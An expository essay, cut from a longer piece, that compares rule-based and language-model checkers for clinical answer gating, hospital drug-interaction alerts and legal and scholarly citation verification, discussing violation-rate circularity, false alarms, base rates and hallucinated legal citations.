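Wu and colleagues attribute the differences without handoff mainly to repair, and say that the models ranked the same on violations as on repair success. This is plausible for most of the models. Qwen often produced a malformed card, which can't be repaired unless it is readable, and fewer than 10% of its repairs succeeded. Sonnet's repairs succeeded 82% to 95% of the time. But Llama 8B doesn't fit. On the synthetic set, it succeeded in 21 of 22 repairs, as many as Sonnet, yet 34.5% of its answers without handoff had violations. This is because the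 gates blocked 69 of its 200 answers outright, which the design allows only for a wrong patient identifier. The model had no chance to repair those answers, so they don't count towards its repair success.

A larger test ran only two models, using 2,935 scenarios drawn from 645 patient encounters at Emory, Grady and the University of Colorado. With handoff and repair, Llama 3.1 70B had a violation rate of 0.0%, and the rules let through 98.0% of its answers. Without handoff, its violation rate was 2.4%. The 8B version also reached 0.0% with handoff, but the rules let through only about 36% of its answers. Without handoff, about 65% of its answers had violations.

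In the larger test, 24.9% of the 70B model's answers had violations without any rules, compared with 8.7% with rules that could only block and no handoff. These rates should be about equal, because blocking doesn't change an answer's text and, without handoff, the original text is still the one counted. For Qwen on the synthetic set, the rate rose from 65% to 82%. Something besides the blocking must have differed between the bare and supervised runs, so the gates can't account for all of the drop from the first column of the table to the later ones.

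### What a 0% violation rate means

The study counts a breach of any of its 15 rules as a violation, and it uses the same rules to block answers before counting. With handoff on, a violation rate close to zero is therefore almost guaranteed, because the program replaces answers that fail with a sentence that passes. The few remaining violations probably involve rules that only flag an answer for review.

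If "wrong" means "rejected by the validator", then $f$, the share of wrong outputs the validator accepts, is zero by definition, regardless of what patients are told. A program that replied "Please consult your healthcare provider" to every question would presumably also score 0%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the rate "does not measure whether the clinical reasoning is correct".

The circularity is harmless for some rules. A patient identifier either matches the session or it doesn't, so the rule fully checks whether the identifier is correct, and a 0% rate is good news. But the rules cover only a small part of what makes advice safe.

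A fine-tuning experiment shows how much the violation rate depends on producing a valid card. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on 1,920 safety examples, and its unsupervised violation rate on PatientSafetyBench, a set of 400 test cases, rose from 42.8% to 56.3%. They report that its clinical reasoning was intact but that it had become worse at producing valid cards. When they added 400 examples of correct formatting, the rate fell to 1.5%. The formatting examples probably didn't make the medical advice that much safer. Similarly, 88 of Qwen's 130 violating answers on the synthetic set had a malformed card, whether or not they had other faults.

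A test on HealthBench Hard, 1,000 difficult conversations written by physicians, shows more clearly that a perfect violation rate can accompany nearly useless answers. With repair and handoff, Llama 8B again had a violation rate of 0.0%, but the rules let through only 9.8% of its answers. Fine-tuning raised that share to 64.3%. Scores on the benchmark's own scoring guide, which doesn't use the 15 rules, were between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1. Wu and colleagues blame the small model for the low scores, which seems right.

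Violation rates also depend on how people read the policy behind the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compiled written policies into gates for customer-service agents. Without a gate, 66.3% of an airline agent's state-changing actions (such as altering a booking) broke the policy under one reading of its clause on customer confirmation, and 36.8% did under a more permissive reading. Under the first reading, the gate cut the rate to 2.6%, but the total number of state-changing actions also fell from 353 to 116. The more useful evidence is that the agent still completed at least as many tasks, according to the benchmark's own check of the final state.

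*MedFailBench* (2026), a benchmark built by clinicians, uses scores of this kind more cautiously. A script with fixed rules assigns provisional safety scores, which the benchmark treats as screening material and does not use to compare models.

### The physician's review

Wu and colleagues' one outside judgement came from an emergency physician, who reviewed 50 outputs from the 70B model's run with repair and was not told what the gates had decided. The gates had allowed 30 of these outputs and intercepted 20.

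The physician rated 5 of the 30 allowed outputs as potentially harmful, and 2 of those 5 as catastrophic. All five came from clinical reasoning errors, including a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological problem and an unsuitable drug. The gates weren't built to catch such errors, and the model could have made every one of them while filling in the card perfectly. This is the most important result in the paper because the same run had a 0.0% violation rate.

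The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs harmful, but found critical information missing from all of them. However, the physician saw only the fixed message that had replaced each answer, and "Consult your provider" is harmless on its face and contains no medical information. The review therefore can't show whether the 20 blocked answers were dangerous, and the rate of false rejections remains unknown. The fixed message can also be harmful in practice. Gringras, a physician at Harvard, argues that the major safety benchmarks count harm from what a model says but miss harm from what it leaves out. IatroBench, his set of 60 clinical scenarios, scores both. By that standard, a patient with stroke symptoms who gets a generic referral message may be worse off than one told bluntly to call an ambulance.

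By a rough calculation, the gates caught at most about a third of the potentially harmful answers in the three-site test. If the rate of 5 in 30 holds for all of the roughly 2,880 allowed answers, about 480 of them were potentially harmful. The block-only run suggests that the rules initially objected to about 255 answers. Even if all 255 were dangerous and every repair or block removed the danger, the gates would have dealt with only 255 of 735 harmful answers. The real share is probably lower, since some of the 255 must have been paperwork errors.

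The sample is large enough for only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for 5 in 30 runs from 7% to 34%, so the "third" could be anywhere from about a fifth to just over a half. One physician made every judgement, and Wu and colleagues note that even trained experts often disagree in such reviews. All 50 outputs came from one model in one configuration. The physician rated no answers from the bare model, so the study provides no evidence that the gates reduced clinically judged harm. They may well have reduced it, especially through the check on patient identity, but testing this would require physicians to rate the original answers, including the blocked ones, with and without the rules.

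There is no human baseline either. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* included one for a different task, writing ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. It found errors with high potential for harm in 0.8% of the physicians' records, 2% of ChatGPT's and 3.1% of DeepSeek's. Without a similar comparison, nobody can say how many of the 30 answers a doctor would have got wrong under the same conditions.

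Clinicians who read the allowed answers may not catch the errors that the gates miss. Wu and colleagues cite a simulation study in which clinicians reliably caught unsafe AI recommendations, but results from real clinics are less reassuring. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of primary care in Africa, evaluators found potentially harmful advice in 115 model responses, or 7.8%. The clinicians appeared to have followed that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in another 42. Handoff protects patients only from answers that the rules stop, so it does not cover the reasoning errors, which were in answers that the rules allowed.

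### Rules judged by an outside standard

A gate can also be tested on planted errors. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues at Duke, October 2026) tests a related system that checks a model's proposed actions when a patient moves from hospital to a nursing facility. The researchers planted five kinds of fault in proposals and counted a success only if the right check fired on the faulty version and not on the original. The gates caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in hospital records. The checks add less than 1% to the time a transaction takes.

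This improves on counting violations, because the pairing penalises a check that fires on everything. But the researchers derived the faults from the gates' own specification, and they say an independently derived set is still needed. No transaction in the test reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the test couldn't show whether the system approves good work. Three of the authors have a patent pending on the methods.

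Developers can look for false rejections with little effort by running their rules on past records. Yu and colleagues replayed their compiled rules over tasks that an agent had completed successfully without a gate. During development, this exposed one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in those runs. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also judges its gates by the benchmark's check of the final state, and warns that an agent can still fail the task after a gate correctly blocks a bad action.

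The toughest outside test of hand-written medical rules, *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), used 2,000 text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians, who didn't know what any of the tools had predicted, labelled 165 of the messages as hazards, with good agreement. The rules looked for keywords and patterns in incoming messages instead of checking a model's answers, so the task differs from Duke's, though the Duke authority gate also relies on patterns and a phrase list.

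| Tool | Hazards found (of 165) | False alarms (of 1,835) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 10 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 237 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53 | 252 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 10 |
| Logistic regression (a simple trained classifier) | 160 | 1,665 |

The rules missed 94% of the hazards. Two of the language models found about five times as many hazards as the rules did, but 17% of their alarms were correct, compared with 24% for the rules. Neither the rules nor the models are good enough to work alone. Basu and colleagues had set a target of catching 80% of hazards while clearing 80% of harmless messages, and no tool or combination of tools reached it.

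They also found that tests on invented cases can mislead. When given similar labelled messages as examples, Claude found every hazard in 41 physician-scripted scenarios. On the real messages, the same kind of help reduced the share of hazards it found from 30% to 22%. The scripted scenarios had fewer colloquialisms and more standard descriptions of hazards. Duke's synthetic set was also based on expert-written cases, so its results may transfer poorly too, although the other Duke scenarios came from real records.

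Basu and colleagues caught more than 80% of hazards only by sending most messages to a clinician. The more selective of their two workable arrangements caught 85.5% of hazards and raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. About nine in ten of those alerts were false, and staff who get that many false warnings can learn to ignore them.

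## Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have used software to check doctors' prescriptions against hand-written rules since long before language models existed, so they have had decades to learn how a stream of false warnings affects staff. This software is a validator in the same sense as one that checks a model's text, and hospitals have run it on many millions of orders.

### How an order-entry system checks a prescription

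Suppose a doctor orders ibuprofen for an inpatient who already takes 12 medicines. The order-entry system, the program in which doctors write prescriptions, looks up the drug in a medication knowledge base. Most hospitals buy this database of drug facts and rules from a specialist company.

The interaction check pairs ibuprofen with each of the 12 medicines and looks up each pair in a table of known interactions, graded by severity. If one of the 12 is the blood thinner warfarin, the check finds a match because taking the two together can cause bleeding. The allergy check compares ibuprofen with the allergies in the patient's record. Depending on the hospital's settings, it also covers related drugs, so a recorded aspirin allergy may trigger an alert. The dose check compares the single dose and the daily total with a limit. Other rules cover duplicate drugs, age, pregnancy and existing diagnoses.

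When a rule fires, an alert appears. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by picking a reason such as "will monitor" from a menu. A few rules are hard stops, which the doctor can't override.

The dose check is a field check, while the interaction check is closer to a whole-output check because it tests whether the medicines are safe together. The interaction check could also trigger many alerts, since 13 medicines make 78 pairs.

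The rules flag harmless orders because they use only coded facts, which often leave out what makes an order safe. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital. Half of them concerned one combination, an injected blood thinner (low-molecular-weight heparin) with a newer blood-thinning tablet. Taking both at once is dangerous, but doctors often switch patients from one to the other, and a rule with too wide a time window treats the switch as an overlap. The study found that false alarms came partly from these wide windows and partly from rules that ignored patients' measurements, such as the heart-rhythm reading that shows whether a risky pair of drugs is having an effect.

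*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports 323 drug-safety alerts per 100 inpatient medication orders at two Saudi hospitals. Prescribers overrode 95% of the inpatient and outpatient alerts combined.

### What prescribers do with the alerts

That override rate is high but not unusual. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and found that prescribers overrode 79.8% of them (95% interval 73.0% to 86.7%). *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gave an earlier pooled estimate of 90%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies covering many types of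 alert and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

Clinicians can be right to override an alert. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians later reviewed the patients' records and judged the overrides against written criteria. The share of overrides found appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100% across studies. O'Sullivan and colleagues report a similarly wide range, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides inappropriate.

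Part of that spread comes from the type of alert. In one outpatient study in Poly and colleagues' review, 92% of allergy-alert overrides were appropriate, compared with only 12% of kidney-function alert overrides. Doctors overrode both types at almost the same rate, 77% and 78%. This is consistent with alert fatigue, in which people who get many irrelevant warnings start dismissing them all.

Evidence from other places is mixed. At the teaching hospital with 38,409 alerts, prescribers overrode 88.2%, and the pharmacists who reviewed overrides made recommendations in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that most overrides were harmless. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. Prescribers accepted 40% of alerts, and reviewers judged 68.2% of a sample of overrides appropriate. The remaining overrides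 put patients at risk of harms such as dangerous drops in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode most often, so it may exaggerate the problem.

It is hard to show that drug interaction alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, found only eight suitable controlled studies, with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval includes a worthwhile benefit, so the alerts may still work.

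### Why rare errors produce mostly false alarms

Even an accurate rule would produce mostly false alarms if harmful orders are rare. Suppose a rule flags 95% of harmful orders and only 5% of harmless ones. If a share $q$ of all orders is harmful, the share of alerts that are right is

$$\frac{0.95q}{0.95q + 0.05(1-q)}$$

For 100,000 orders, this gives:

| Harmful orders | Correct alerts | False alarms | Harmful orders missed | Share of alerts that are right |
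|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 500 | 67.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 50 | 16.1% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 5 | 1.9% |

In every row, the rule classifies 95% of orders correctly. But a doctor who overrides every alert without reading it makes the right decision 84% of the time when 1% of orders are harmful, and 98% of the time when 0.1% are. We should therefore expect high override rates even with good rules and attentive doctors. Someone still has to deal with every alert, just as someone would have to handle every answer that Duke's gates escalated.

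Catching more of the harmful orders hardly changes these figures. If 0.1% of orders are harmful, catching all of them would add only five correct alerts, compared with about 5,000 false ones. Reducing false alarms helps far more, but even a tenfold reduction would leave only 16% of alerts correct. For half of them to be correct, the rule could flag only about one in a thousand harmless orders.

Hospitals can make drug-safety alerts more effective by showing only the most dangerous warnings. *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, a news item from the nurse leaders' association AONL, describes a randomised trial in nine intensive care units. When the system showed alerts only for high-risk interactions, staff gave patients 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations.

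### Dangerous orders that raise no alert

Hospitals can also switch off too many alerts. Many US hospitals test for this with a tool from the Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospital safety. Staff enter 10 to 14 invented patients into the live system. A licensed prescriber then orders unsafe medicines for them, based on real cases, and records any warnings. The score is the share of these orders that trigger a correct warning.

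In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) ran the 2018 version of this test on Medi-Span, a commercial knowledge base. With every alert switched on, Medi-Span scored 94%. Hospitals using it averaged 65.7% that year, with scores from 24.2% to 100%. On average, these hospitals failed to flag 18.8% of the orders that could have killed a patient.

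The gaps were mostly in rules that need more context. Hospitals caught 96.6% of allergy errors, but only 36.1% of drugs unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis and 22% of those unsuitable for the patient's age. Medi-Span caught all of these errors when fully switched on, so the rules existed, but some hospitals had disabled them and others probably lacked the data to trigger them. For example, hospitals struggle to keep pregnancy status up to date, and without it an alert about harm to a fetus can't fire.

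The brand of health-record software explained only about 0.1% of the variation in scores. In a later test in 2024, 16 hospitals in one group scored anywhere from 26% to 89%, even though they all used the same record software and knowledge base. A rule is deterministic only for a given configuration, and hospitals configure their rules very differently.

Hospitals did better than the full Medi-Span product in one category, drugs given by the wrong route, where they caught 95.3% and it caught 50%. Many hospitals remove dangerous routes from the ordering menu. For example, the cancer drug vincristine can be catastrophic if injected into the spinal canal, so some systems offer it only as an intravenous injection or infusion. Removing an option creates no alert for anyone to ignore, but it works only where people can state in advance that the option is never right.

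The Leapfrog score doesn't count false alarms, so a hospital could score well by switching on every alert, and its doctors might then ignore them. Co and colleagues cite an earlier study that linked each 5% increase in the score to 43% fewer preventable drug injuries. At that rate, a hospital scoring 20 points higher would have about 90% fewer injuries, which is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' results. Hospitals that score well are probably also careful in other ways.

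### Language models as the checker

Language models can read the notes that contain the missing context, so several teams have tried using them to review prescriptions. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) planted 91 errors in 40 invented cases across 16 specialties in Singapore. The errors came from hospital incident reports. Six pharmacists reviewed one set of cases alone and a different set with the output of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. They did the two reviews in random order, at least a day apart. A third arm used the model alone.

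The pharmacists correctly identified 46% of the problems by themselves and 61% with the model. The differences among the three arms were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), so six pharmacists were too few to settle whether the model helped. The model also seems to have misled them on doses, where their accuracy fell from 52% to 43%. Ong and colleagues presented the model as an alternative to rule-based alerts but didn't compare it with any, because those systems vary so much between hospitals. The cases averaged more than two errors each, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

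A study from a Shanghai hospital found a much bigger effect. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), two junior pharmacists reviewed 213 real prescriptions, 62 of which experts had judged inappropriate. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked unaided and the other had alerts from Qwen3-14B, a small open model running on the hospital's own server. The pharmacists caught 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions without the model and 98% with it, and the average review time fell from 2.33 to 1.12 minutes.

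By itself, the model flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions and 15 appropriate ones. The pharmacists dismissed 10 of the 15 false alarms, accepted the other 5, and overrode one correct alert. They accepted 86% of alerts, whereas doctors override a roughly similar share of interaction alerts. The base rate probably explains much of the high acceptance rate, because 29% of the prescriptions were inappropriate and about 80% of the alerts were therefore correct. Liu and colleagues calculate that the share of correct alerts would fall to about 53% if 10% of prescriptions were inappropriate, and to 35% if 5% were. At 1%, it would be about 9%, and pharmacists might well start clicking past the alerts.

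The sample also favored the model in other ways. Most of the errors were drugs that didn't match the recorded diagnosis, and none was a clinically significant drug interaction, the type of error the older rules are mainly meant to catch. Because the model missed no errors, the study couldn't test whether pharmacists who rely on its alerts would notice an error it failed to flag.

Much of the model's accuracy came from a rule-like step, in which a program matched each drug's code to its official package insert and put the relevant text into the prompt. The model made false statements about 42 of the 213 prescriptions without this text and 10 with it. Eight of those 10 concerned drug interactions, the model's weakest area and the one that a simple table of drug pairs handles best.

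Models can still misjudge context when they have the patient's history. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b the coded records of 277 patients in England, without doctors' free-text notes. According to an expert clinician, the model flagged every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83.1% of those who had none. But it got all the problems and the proposed remedy right for only 46.9% of patients, so a correct alert could still direct the doctor to the wrong problem or remedy. Failures of contextual reasoning, such as applying standard guidelines without adjusting for the patient or misunderstanding how care works in practice, outnumbered factual errors by six to one.

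### Do rules and models catch different errors?

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Hybrid Knowledge-Grounded Framework for Safety and Traceability in Prescription Verification*, provide the most direct comparison. They ran a hospital's rule system, which doctors and pharmacists had maintained for over 20 years, and a new model-based system on the same 100 inpatient cases. Each case had five categories to check, such as dosage and interactions, and there were 37 errors in total. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

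| Reviewer | Errors found (of 37) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Senior pharmacist, from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Hospital's rules | 25 | 23 |
| Model with drug database | 26 | 9 |

The model-based system found one more error than the rules and raised far fewer false alarms. The rules missed every risk in the "special populations" category, such as a drug unsuitable for a patient who is frail or has poor kidney function, because the relevant facts were usually in notes and laboratory reports. The model found most of these risks. Since the totals are nearly equal, the rules must have caught errors in other categories that the model missed. In a typical false alarm, the model flagged ordinary saline as having no medical purpose when staff were using it to dissolve drugs or flush lines.

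The comparison probably favours the model, though, because the same pharmacist produced the reference answers in a second review, this time using information from the new system's own drug database. Errors that the database didn't cover were less likely to count.

The new system is also a hybrid, in which a model splits the review into tasks, fixed rules write the database queries, and the model compares the results with the prescription. In a separate test on over 1,000 synthetic prescriptions, the complete system found 95% of errors, compared with 52% for a model without the database. Its 95% rate is well above the 70% it achieved on real cases, perhaps because another model wrote the synthetic errors by deliberately contradicting package inserts.

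Zhu and colleagues didn't test the rules and the model together, but their counts show why it matters how a hospital combines them. If the model only filtered the rules' alerts, it could remove some of the 23 false alarms but couldn't catch any of the 12 errors that the rules missed. If it reviewed every prescription alongside the rules, it could catch some of those 12 errors but would add false alarms of its own.

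There is less evidence on filtering alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* notes that earlier language-model studies of alert systems had not used patients' own data to decide which alerts to suppress. Its method doesn't need a language model for the simplest cases. If the record shows that a patient has already received a drug without trouble, the system stores that tolerance as an explicit fact and can use it to identify later allergy alerts as false. A model might help when the evidence is spread across sources, such as a doctor's note describing a reaction and an order for an antihistamine, but the paper says researchers still have to test this.

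## Checking citations in legal and research writing

Citations are easier to check than hospital orders because each citation identifies the source to check. Hospital rules miss many dangerous orders because the relevant facts are in notes the rules can't process. A citation checker needs to establish that the source exists, that it contains the quoted passage, that it is still valid law, and that it supports the sentence citing it. A program can do the first three with look-ups and text searches, but the fourth requires understanding both texts.

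### What a program can look up

American lawyers cite a decision by its name and its place in a published series. In *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, the volume is 678, the series is F. Supp. 3d and the first page is 443. A program can pick out these parts by their fixed pattern, look them up in an index and compare the name it finds with the name in the brief. The name matters because an invented case can be cited with a real case's number. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a Pennsylvania lawyer who cited "Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs." with a number that belongs to an unrelated case, *Dolberry v. Jakob*.

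Free Law Project, an American non-profit, runs a free look-up of this kind. According to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), it matches citations against more than 18 million in the organisation's CourtListener database and flags those it can't find. Genuine citations can be missing too. The Princeton test set used by Liu and colleagues included 132 that returned nothing on CourtListener. A rule that treated every missing citation as invented would have wrongly rejected all 132, so a program needs a third result, "unresolved", as well as "found" and "contradicted".

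In the second step, the program standardizes spacing and typography, then searches the decision for the quoted words. It needs extra rules for the ellipses and square brackets that lawyers use to mark omissions and changes. Matching that is too strict rejects correct text, which is also a problem in programs that fill in long questionnaires.

The third step uses a citator, a database that records how later courts have treated each decision. Westlaw, a commercial legal database, puts a red flag on a case that is no longer good law on at least one point. The program only has to read the flag, because the citator already contains the legal judgement. But a lawyer may properly cite a flagged case on a different point, so blocking every flagged case would also reject some proper citations.

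### A real case cited for something it does not say

In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware's Court of Chancery, filed a brief they had revised with an AI tool but not verified. It contained fictitious citations and fabricated quotations. The lawyers filed a corrected version the day after the other side pointed this out.

The corrected brief still cited a 2002 decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, to support the claim that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people who must act in another's interest) almost always have a financial stake aligned with the organisation they serve. The judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, Will (2026), wrote that this idea does not appear in *Perconti*, which is about using corporate funds for personal benefit.

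*Perconti* exists and the citation number is right, so the brief passes the first step. The correction removed the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements, so the second step has nothing to test. If no later court has overruled *Perconti*, the brief passes the third step too. Only someone who reads the decision can find the error. The correction also made the brief harder to check, much as a model can "repair" the amoxicillin label by changing the number that revealed the mistake.

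A program can't complete the fourth step by comparing words, because *Perconti* and the false sentence are both about people's personal interests in the companies they serve. The checker has to separate what the court decided from what it merely described, then judge whether that decision covers the new claim. Lawyers also argue by analogy, so a case can properly support a sentence that appears nowhere in it.

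### How many invented citations courts have found

The best-known case is still *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, now keeps a public database of such cases. In December 2025 it had 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it had 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers.

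Some false citation cases involve judges and arbitrators. Charlotin lists a Georgia murder appeal in which both a prosecutor and a judge relied on false citations, and a Quebec arbitration award that a court annulled for citing authorities that didn't exist.

The number of cases per quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November and would reach about 200 at that pace, although late additions could raise the total. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and told Robert that the number of cases isn't large, all things considered. The tools may include citation look-ups, so the decline doesn't show that models can cite accurately without them.

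Liu and colleagues are less optimistic. They gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of the model behind free ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 citations. The share of invented or mismatched citations was about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release and 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These results end in late 2025, before the decline in court cases, so both findings can be right.

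The database mostly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses errors nobody noticed. Of the 50 newest entries in a copy from early May 2026, 42 involved at least one invented source, 6 involved only false quotations or misdescriptions of real sources, and 2 had no category. Invented sources probably make up so much of the count more because they are easy to prove than because they are common. Still, a simple look-up before filing could have exposed a problem in most of these cases.

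Subtler citation errors reach judges. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places in one motion where lawyers misquoted authorities or cited ones that didn't support the point or came from the wrong jurisdiction.

### Research tools that retrieve real decisions

Legal publishers tried to prevent such errors with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches for relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, a Stanford-led study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested such claims on three commercial products.

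The researchers registered 202 questions in advance, so they couldn't pick the questions after seeing the answers. The set included bar exam questions, questions about overturned cases, simple facts and questions with a false premise. Legal experts graded every answer by hand, and a second grader agreed on 85.4% of a sample. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim.

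Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Of the two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on 33%, while Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one in six but gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to more than 60%. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval. But the Thomson Reuters tools also answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's. The tests took place between March and May 2024, so the figures are not a guide to current products.

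The causes of the errors are likely to outlast the current error rates. Retrieval favours texts that look similar to the question. When asked about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictitious judge, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was called Luther. Even with the right document, the tools sometimes reported the opposite of what the court had decided. Westlaw's tool said that a court had recognised the property rights of players in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the defendant company had announced. A quotation check would have accepted the key words because they appear in the decision.

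Validity checks also had gaps. When asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI stated the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a later case that described the old standard. No court had overturned that later case, so the citator gave it a positive symbol even though the answer was wrong. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without any citation. Magesh and colleagues suspected that it was suppressing red-flagged citations after writing the text. If so, the rule removed the warning and left the false statement, as the Delaware lawyers did when they deleted their quotation marks.

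Evidence on 2026 tools is thinner. Charlotin lists three American cases from late April 2026 in which lawyers filed invented decisions and the tool named was LexisNexis, its Protégé assistant or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel. Three cases aren't enough to estimate error rates, and a lawyer may have used another tool as well. The legal AI company Harvey tested AI-written briefs in 2026 with real court records, and in part of the test the models could search CourtListener. According to Hicks's summary, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments. A citator can flag decisions that have been set aside, but no look-up would find the other two problems, because they aren't citation errors.

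### Can a model do the fourth step?

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took about 2,750 real citations from court opinions and briefs and altered some of them. The easy alterations cited an unrelated case, while the hard ones kept the right case but changed the page. The model was then given the lawyer's paragraph and the text at the cited location, and had to classify whether the text supported the paragraph. A wrong page is often a minor slip in practice, but it makes a good test because the text there is real and on topic but usually doesn't support the claim.

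Fourteen model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, because they often accepted a page that merely discussed the same subject. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 improved from 49% to 60% on opinions. Three legal analysts agreed with the test's labels only 84% to 88% of the time, so a perfect score may not be possible.

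Models that caught more errors tended to raise more false alarms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 citations in a set of opinions point to the wrong page. At the measured rates, Claude Opus 4.6 would find 7 of the 20 and wrongly flag 40 good citations. GPT-5.4 with more reasoning would find 12 and wrongly flag 128. Someone would have to check every flagged citation, and the unflagged ones would still include 8 or 13 errors, depending on the model. None of these models is among the newest, and a stronger one may do much better.

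Liu and colleagues tested models on the whole task by planting errors in excerpts from older briefs and letting the models search databases and the web. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the planted errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.8, found 62.8%, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. Half of the excerpts contained a planted error. Ordinary filings would probably contain far fewer errors, so a larger share of flags would be false.

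GPT-5 found 83.2% of misrepresented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, its worst category. Free databases often lack the official page numbers, so a better model wouldn't fix all of those misses. Of the invented citations, mismatched names and altered quotations it missed, 36.7% were missed because it ran out of its 30 permitted steps, and another 30.6% because it behaved unreliably, such as by stopping before it had checked every citation. An ordinary program that goes through the citations one by one doesn't stop early or repeat a failed search.

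### Exact checks only cover what they test

Citation checking is the best argument for giving exact questions to exact programs. A program can give a definite yes or no on whether a document identifier leads to a record and whether a quoted passage occurs in the source. Using a second model for these checks adds uncertainty for no benefit, and two models with similar training may make the same mistake. The model can then be used for the narrower question of whether a retrieved passage supports a particular claim.

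A small simulation from July 2026, built to support this argument, also shows the argument's main weakness. A rule-based checker gave each source 100 points and deducted some for age, a suspicious web domain or phrases typical of conspiracy theories. It accepted all 100 sources in a hand-verified set. In a mixed run of about 48 genuine and 52 fabricated sources, it rejected 19, all of them fabricated, so its precision in detecting fabricated sources was 100% and its recall was 37%.

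The other 33 fakes passed because no rule applied to them. Of the 81 sources that the checker accepted, only 59% were genuine, compared with 48% before any checking, so a reader who took "not rejected" to mean "verified" would have been badly misled. The fakes were artificial, and the rules never looked up whether a source existed. Such a lookup would probably have caught many of them. The low recall is therefore a fault of this particular specification, which its developer could locate and repair.

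Checkers for research papers look up the sources. *CheckIfExist* (2026) searches three scholarly databases and scores how closely the text of a reference matches a record. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) found that wrong authors revealed fake references far more often than wrong titles did, because models invent very plausible titles.

The developer still has to decide how much of a mismatch makes a reference fake. *CiteAudit* (2026) uses a strict rule that can be written as a product over five fields, namely title, authors, identifier, venue and year:

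$$S = m_{\text{title}} \times m_{\text{authors}} \times m_{\text{id}} \times m_{\text{venue}} \times m_{\text{year}}$$

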